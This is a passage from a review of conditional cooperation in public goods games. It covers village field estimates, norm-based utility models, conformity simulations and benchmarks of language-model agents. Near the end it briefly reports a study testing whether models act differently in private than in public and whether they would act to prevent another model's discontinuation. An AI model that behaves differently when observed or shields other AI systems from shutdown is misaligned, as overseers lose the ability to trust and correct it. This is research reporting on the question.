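The best evidence for influence would be that players gave more because their groupmates had given more, which a simple correlation cannot show. If Ann's giving rises and falls with her groupmates' giving, they may have been following her, or something may have affected the whole village at once. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, a variable that affects the groupmates' giving and can affect Ann's only through it. They then measure how Ann's giving responds to the part of her groupmates' giving that the instrument predicts.

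The researchers first subtracted each player's average contribution and the village's average in each round. This removes stable differences in generosity and anything that affected a whole village in one round. Their main instrument was what the groupmates gave two rounds earlier. To measure how her groupmates' giving in round 4 affected Ann's giving in round 5, they used only the part of the groupmates' round-4 giving that their round-3 giving predicts. Events in rounds 4 and 5 cannot have caused choices in round 3, so they cannot distort the estimate. They estimated that Ann gives 1.008 lempiras more for each extra lempira that her groupmates averaged in the previous round, with a standard error of 0.017.

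To estimate influence within the same round, the researchers used the make-up of the group, such as how many of Ann's groupmates were men, Indigenous or without a religion. This was random and Ann could not see it, so it could affect her only through her groupmates' contributions. The estimated effect was close to zero, as the researchers expected, because players choose at the same time and cannot copy a choice they have not seen.

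But the second result casts doubt on the first. Suppose chance gives Ann groupmates who tend to give one lempira more than other people, in round 4 as well as in round 5. If she followed last round's average one for one, she would also give about one lempira more in round 5, and the estimated same-round effect of her group's make-up would be close to 1. An estimate near zero is therefore evidence against strong following, unless it is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

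The main instrument also has a weakness, because Ann saw round 3 herself. In Fischbacher and Gächter's formula for beliefs, the last round has a weight of 0.415 and the round before it 0.569 × 0.415, or about 0.24. If villagers also remember more than one round, what Ann saw in round 3 affects her giving directly, and the method wrongly counts that as an effect of round 4. The estimate of 1.008 would then be closer to the effect of a lasting rise in her groupmates' giving than to the effect of a rise in a single round.

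Other methods in the same study give very different answers:

| Method | Ann's response to one more lempira from her groupmates last round |
| --- | --- |
| Instrument: groupmates' giving two rounds earlier | 1.01 |
| Instrument: group's make-up combined with the previous round in other villages | Between −0.14 and 0.90 |
| Regression that removes each player's average and village-wide changes | 0.75 |
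| Regression with random differences between players and their background traits | 0.00 |

The range in the second row does not include the headline estimate. The researchers also found that Ann's giving was related to what her groupmates gave in the current round, which she could not yet have seen. In the third row's regression, each extra lempira they gave in that round was associated with 0.18 lempiras more from Ann. The researchers therefore treat their regression results as associations. When they sorted players into types, even the conditional cooperators gave only about a third of a lempira more for each extra lempira from their groupmates, and the 40 percent of players in the "other" category gave about a third of a lempira less.

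The strongest evidence against one-for-one following is that the lasting differences in giving were mostly between individual players rather than between groups. If each player gave exactly what the other four had averaged in the previous round, members of the same group would soon look alike, and the lasting differences would be between groups. For example, if five players started by giving 12, 10, 6, 4 and 3 lempiras, they would give between 5.75 and 8 in round 2, and by round 3 they would all be within about a third of a lempira of 7. In Honduras, lasting differences between players account for 62 percent of the variation in contributions, differences between villages for 3 percent, and differences between groups for none. The rest is change from round to round. People therefore seem to have followed one another much less closely than the headline estimate implies.

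This also weakens the proposal to start groups off well by getting socially central people to give early. The researchers did not vary who gave early, and each additional friend was associated with giving only 0.03 lempiras more per round.

### A norm term that repels

The researchers explain the two paths with a utility function. If c is what Ann gives and m is what her groupmates averaged in the previous round, it is

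U = own payoff + d × √c − h × exp(−k × (c − m)²).

The researchers call the second term altruism, but it depends only on Ann's own gift, so it is a warm glow. The third term, which concerns the norm, contains an exponential that equals 1 when Ann gives exactly m and shrinks toward zero as her gift moves away from m. Because the term has a minus sign, she loses h by matching the others and almost nothing by giving a very different amount. The sign is deliberate, since the researchers name the term "aversion to being at the norm".

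Suppose d is 2.94, so that Ann would give 6 lempiras if she did not care about the norm, and that h and k are both 1. If the others also averaged 6, giving 6 yields a utility of 2.60, giving 4 yields 3.46 and giving 8 yields 3.50. She gives 8. Her best whole number of lempiras for other averages is:

| Others' average last round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
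| Ann gives | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

As the others' giving approaches the amount she prefers, she gives more than they do, but when it gets too close she gives less. Her giving rises one for one with theirs over a short range but does not rise overall, so this function cannot explain an estimate of about 1. A conformity penalty that grows with distance could explain it, and an appendix to the study prints the term in that form, with no minus sign inside the exponential.

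The researchers need the repelling version to explain why people split. In their model, everyone starts by giving the same amount, and small changes spread if they raise utility. Giving first moves to the amount at which the warm glow from one more lempira equals its cost of 0.6 (6 lempiras in the example). Everyone now gives the average and incurs the full norm penalty. Someone who gives slightly more or less loses a little benefit but avoids some of the penalty. If k × h is above 0.025, the reduced penalty outweighs the lost benefit in both directions, and the population divides into high and low contributors. With a conformity penalty, giving more or less makes a person worse off, so the population never divides.

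The theory therefore derives two paths by assuming that people avoid the average, which contradicts the main estimate that they match it.

The fitted values do not support either motive. The estimated strength of the norm term, 2 × k × h, was below 0.1 for about 96 percent of players. Under two other assumptions about how quickly the warm glow diminishes, it was zero for everyone. A player's estimate was also unrelated to how closely that player had followed the group. If the norm term is zero, the model does not cause a uniform population to split.

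Differences in warm glow could produce high and low contributors without any norm. The estimated strength of warm glow, d, was between 1.9 and 3.4 for the middle half of the players. In the model, a player with no norm term gives (d/1.2)² lempiras, which is 2.5 when d is 1.9 and 8 when d is 3.4. The researchers report that most players' best contribution is the full 12 lempiras, but that does not follow from their formula.

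### When conformity pays

Ten rounds are too few to show whether conformity would survive where people abandon habits that serve them badly. Dong, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, studied this with simulated players who have two traits: how much they give in the first round, and how far they then move toward the others' average:

next contribution = own contribution + p × (others' average − own contribution)

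A player with p = 0 never changes, and one with p = 1 always copies last round's average. More successful combinations of traits spread through the population, and small random changes occasionally create new ones.

In groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6 and ten expected rounds, the outcome depends on whether p is above one third. Suppose everyone has the same p and Ann gives one token more than the others in the first round. The group's average rises by 0.25 and stays higher, because the others together increase their giving by as much as she reduces hers. Each extra token in the average earns every member 0.6 per round, so she gains 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 per round, or 1.5 over ten rounds.

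But she bears a cost for as long as she gives more than the average. In the first round she gives 0.75 more, and the gap shrinks faster when p is larger. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the total cost is 0.75/(0.1 + 1.2p). It is 7.5 tokens if nobody conforms, 0.6 if everyone copies fully, and exactly 1.5 when p is one third. When p is above one third, generous openings spread until everyone gives everything, and when it is below one third, giving disappears.

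Conformity helps here because conformists copy generosity, which gives a selfish player a reason to give first. But nothing keeps p above one third. When everybody gives everything, conformists and unconditional givers behave alike and earn the same, so p drifts at random. Once it falls too low, free riders take over. In a population of free riders, p can drift upward in the same way until opening generously is profitable again. The simulated population swung back and forth between full cooperation and none.

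Dong and colleagues point out that Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates correspond to a p of about 0.415, which is on the cooperative side. In the original study, however, that number describes how people updated their beliefs about what others would contribute. People then contributed less than they expected others to, and the conforming rule does not include this shortfall.

Conformity can also affect what people say more than what they do. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) models pairs of people who share a job such as clearing a snowdrift. Each person decides whether to help and states whether helping is right. Besides the material payoff, players value acting on their stated belief (coherence) and stating a belief that matches what others say or do (conformity).

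Suppose the job costs 1/3 in total and is worth 1/2 to each player, and norms make up a fifth of the utility, divided equally between coherence and conformity. In one of the two stable outcomes, everybody says helping is right and helps 87.5 percent of the time. In the other, everybody says the opposite and helps 12.5 percent of the time. If players value conformity but not coherence, people in the two outcomes still say opposite things, but they help exactly half the time in both. In this model, a norm changes behaviour only if people want their actions to agree with their words.

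When Zimmaro and colleagues let people also imitate one another's taste for conformity, some populations split into two groups that differed in how often they cooperated and how much they cared about conforming. This resembles the Honduran pattern and doesn't require anyone to dislike the average. But the split was most common when clearing the snow alone was better than leaving it. People then did best by doing the opposite of their partner, which isn't true in a public goods game.

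In all these models, anyone can meet anyone. In the simulations by Manfredi and colleagues described earlier, players instead copy their neighbours in a network, both to conform and to earn more. Half of them contribute at the start. When the players form a ring and each has four neighbours, a lone free rider among contributors earns more than they do, so a free rider who cares only about payoffs never starts contributing. With even a little conformity, such free riders eventually contribute, and with a multiplier of 4 or 5 everybody does. Rewiring a few links at random nearly eliminates conformity's effect on average cooperation.

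On networks with a few highly connected players, by contrast, every simulation with strong conformity ended with either everybody or nobody contributing. For multipliers from 3 to 5, the two outcomes were about equally likely. Raising the benefit of cooperation hardly changed the odds, because payoffs had so little influence on players' choices.

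## Do language-model agents cooperate conditionally?

Researchers have begun to run these games with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of people. This only makes sense if the models play as people do, and conditional cooperation is one test of that. Human players start by giving about half their tokens, respond to what others give, and give little by the end. Unlike the neural-network agents described earlier, language models have no list of values that researchers chose for them, but they have learned from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of these same experiments.

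### Twelve models in the standard game

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve models play ten rounds of the public goods game, with the usual groups of four, 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Anyone can download the models, and all are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model, and most models played 30 games. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf set the human benchmark for contributions at 50 percent of the endowment in round 1 and 15 percent in round 10. A model counted as matching people if its average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the benchmark. One model finished too few games to count.

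| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Eight of the eleven remaining models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and three didn't change. Only Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave less, and it started far lower than people do.

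Even the first-round match is weak evidence that the model behaves like people. Half the endowment is the obvious contribution for a player with no particular view, and Qwen3-14B averaged exactly half in every game. The human average includes people who give nothing, people who give everything and people in between.

The models also responded oddly to other features of the game. The option to punish free riders kept cooperation high among people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Qwen2.5-7B gave 21 points more when the prompt described its character in a table instead of a sentence.

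Bin Tareaf notes that small models cannot show how the strongest ones behave. They also played with any optional reasoning mode switched off.

### A rule that declines and a learner that doesn't

For comparison, Bin Tareaf ran two simple programs in the same game. One followed a conditional-cooperator rule based on the Zurich experiment, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment, much as people's do. The other was a Roth–Erev learner, which favours choices with a high running score, as Horita and colleagues' models do. Its contributions fell by only 3 percentage points.

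This result seems to favor conditional cooperation over payoff-based learning, but only slightly. A rule that matched others exactly would have stayed at 48 percent, so this one must already include some free riding or a tendency to give less than others. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations had already shown that such schedules produce the decline.

The learner's failure depends on how it learns. Suppose Ann is such a learner, each of her 21 possible contributions starts with a score of 20, and the others give 10 tokens on average. If she gives nothing, she earns 32, which raises that contribution's score to 52 and her chance of choosing it again from 4.8 to 11.5 percent. If she gives all 20 tokens, she earns 20, and her chance of repeating that choice also rises, to 9.1 percent. Every choice earns something, so the learner reinforces whatever it does, and ten rounds are too few for the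 small difference between choices to matter.

Lower starting scores would make the Roth–Erev learner learn faster, but mostly by locking in its first few choices. A learner that compares its payoff with an aspiration, as in the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues, would instead drop choices that pay less than that aspiration. People evidently learn faster than the Roth–Erev learner. In Lausanne, players who saw only their own payoffs cut their giving by 3.6 percentage points per round, more than the Roth–Erev learner did in ten rounds. This comparison is evidence against only one learner with one setting, and a better one might still reproduce the human decline.

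### Rising schedules and flat contributions

A model can fill in a contribution table much as people do and still fail to reproduce the decline in contributions over repeated rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asked Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes how much they would give, given the others' average contribution. The slope of their contributions against that average increased with model size, from 0.12–0.23 in a small model to 0.47–0.70 in the largest, about where Teo places human conditional cooperators. But over ten rounds of play, the models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size, while those in Teo's human comparison data fell by 0.91.

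Flat contributions don't establish Teo's conclusion that the models hold a fixed level of play and do not revise their beliefs as the game goes on, though it may be true. The outcome also depends on how high the contribution schedule is. The average human schedule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated was 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average, and a group that follows it repeatedly ends up giving 1.7 tokens each. But if four agents each give 5 + 0.6 × the others' average and start at 10 tokens, they give 11 in the next round, then 11.6, and climb towards 12.5. Their contributions rise even though they respond to one another more strongly than the average person does. The models may differ from people less in how they respond to others than in how much they give when others give nothing.

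In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed copies of a language model on the students' networks from the Aragón school experiment, with the same payoffs. They tried nine open-weight models and kept the one whose average cooperation came closest to the students', a version of Meta's Llama 4. This model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off.

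The individual behaviour behind that curve differed between the students and the model's copies. On the grid, the students' personal cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the copies. After cooperating, the copies' chance of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 points from that of students with equally cooperative neighbours. After defecting, the copies and the students responded to cooperative neighbours in opposite directions. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random cut the 40-point error to about 26.

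Wunder and colleagues' rule also produced a realistic average but unrealistic individuals. Here, the average is good partly because the researchers chose the model for it.

### Free riders and fixed shares

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that several models that reason at length before answering find the selfish strategy. In their game, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each copy first chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without that option.

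In the human experiment on which the study was based, people gave 18.3 tokens on average. Four conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 5.4 and gave five or fewer 69 percent of the time. The larger o1-preview averaged 9.2.

The study's title attributes lower giving to reasoning, but in one comparison giving rose with reasoning effort. o3-mini, another reasoning model, gave 9.3 tokens at the lowest of three effort levels, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. At the highest level, though, most copies gave a lot while about three in ten gave almost nothing. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

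*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer language models in a collective-risk game like the one Szekely and colleagues ran in Spain. Six players had 40 units each and could give 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the pool fell short, there was a stated probability that everyone would lose what they had kept.

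Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk from 10 to 100 percent. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 percent and never when it was 10 percent. Four models also gave money when the risk was zero, although it protected nobody. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered. This reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3, but the model still gave 19.8 when the risk was 10 percent.

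The models responded to their partners, but seldom as conditional cooperators would. In some games, five scripted partners either always gave nothing or always gave the maximum. The table shows how many units each model gave before the outcome was settled.

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
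| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more when its partners were generous. The other models gave less, which is sensible in a game with a target, since generous partners will reach it without their help. But these models also gave more when their partners gave nothing and the target was out of reach.

### Stronger models in repeated games

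The models above are mostly small or cheap versions. Larger models have played more prisoner's dilemmas than public goods games, and in the prisoner's dilemmas some of them cooperate more conditionally than people do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in ten-round games whose length the models knew in advance.

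| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Cooperates in last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

By contrast, an Aragón student on the grid who had just cooperated was only 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate again when all neighbours had cooperated than when none had. The gap in Affonso's table may overstate how much the models respond to their partners, because some of the scripted opponents copied the model's last move. A model that simply kept cooperating would therefore often face a partner who had just cooperated.

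The last column shows cooperation in the final round, which gives some evidence about motive. Nobody can reward or punish a player after that round, so a player who cooperates only to keep the partner cooperating should stop then. The two Gemini models did stop, and a selfish player would also have cooperated conditionally until then. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in such games. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but says it may not have reasoned backward from the end.

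*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. A model that cooperates in the tenth round of a repeated game but not in a one-shot game may be responding to earlier cooperation, continuing a habit or following a script for repeated games. The Zurich contribution table could help separate these explanations because it varies others' contributions within a one-shot game.

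Other recent models also return generosity. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tests even newer models on tasks where a model could share credits with another model or prevent its discontinuation. Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated about as much in private as in public, and the researchers attribute most of its cooperation to something other than expected benefit. GLM 5.3 gave more to models unlike itself when others could see. These tasks test whether cooperation depends on incentives, not whether it rises with what others give, so whether the newest models give more when others do remains an open question.

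### When one player is labelled AI

Language models can also join human groups, which raises the question of whether people cooperate conditionally with them. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play ten rounds online, with 100 tokens per round and a return of 0.375. Each group had three people and one simple program, which the experimenters presented as either a human or an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total and their own payoff after each round.

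Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and declined to between 30 and 40. The label made almost no difference. People in groups with a member labelled "AI" gave 0.4 tokens less on average, and the margin of error ruled out a gap of more than about 4. Contributions did depend on the previous round. People gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had averaged, and 0.28 more for each extra token they themselves had given.

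The figure of 0.14 is a correlation, but comparing the program's strategies can test whether it reflects a causal effect. Replacing a program that gives 100 tokens with one that gives nothing lowers the others' average by 33 tokens. If 0.14 were the true effect, people would then give almost 5 tokens less in the next round. Contributions largely overlapped across the three strategies, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. Either way, the response is much weaker than in the schedules people write in contribution tables.

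The result fits conformity well. A conformist needs to know only the group's average, and the players' behaviour tracked their beliefs about it. The median player expected the others to give 40.8 tokens, and the actual median contribution was 41.0. They thought the others wanted them to give slightly more, at 45.6 tokens. But someone who dislikes unequal payoffs would also look at the average and ignore the label.

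The result is weak evidence against reciprocity. A program has no kind intentions to repay, so reciprocal players might ignore whatever the AI gives. One of their three groupmates would then no longer count, and their response to the group's average should be about a third weaker than in groups they believe to be all human, perhaps 0.14 instead of 0.21. The measured difference was 0.02 in the opposite direction, but its margin of error easily includes a drop of 0.07. Moreover, two of the three programs never changed their contribution, so in those groups every change that players saw came from the other two people, who did have intentions.

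Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups where nobody can see who gave what. They contrast this conclusion with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed all their partners were machines cooperated less. The Prague experiment tests reciprocity more directly because it removed the intentions of all three groupmates at once. The students' schedules hardly changed.
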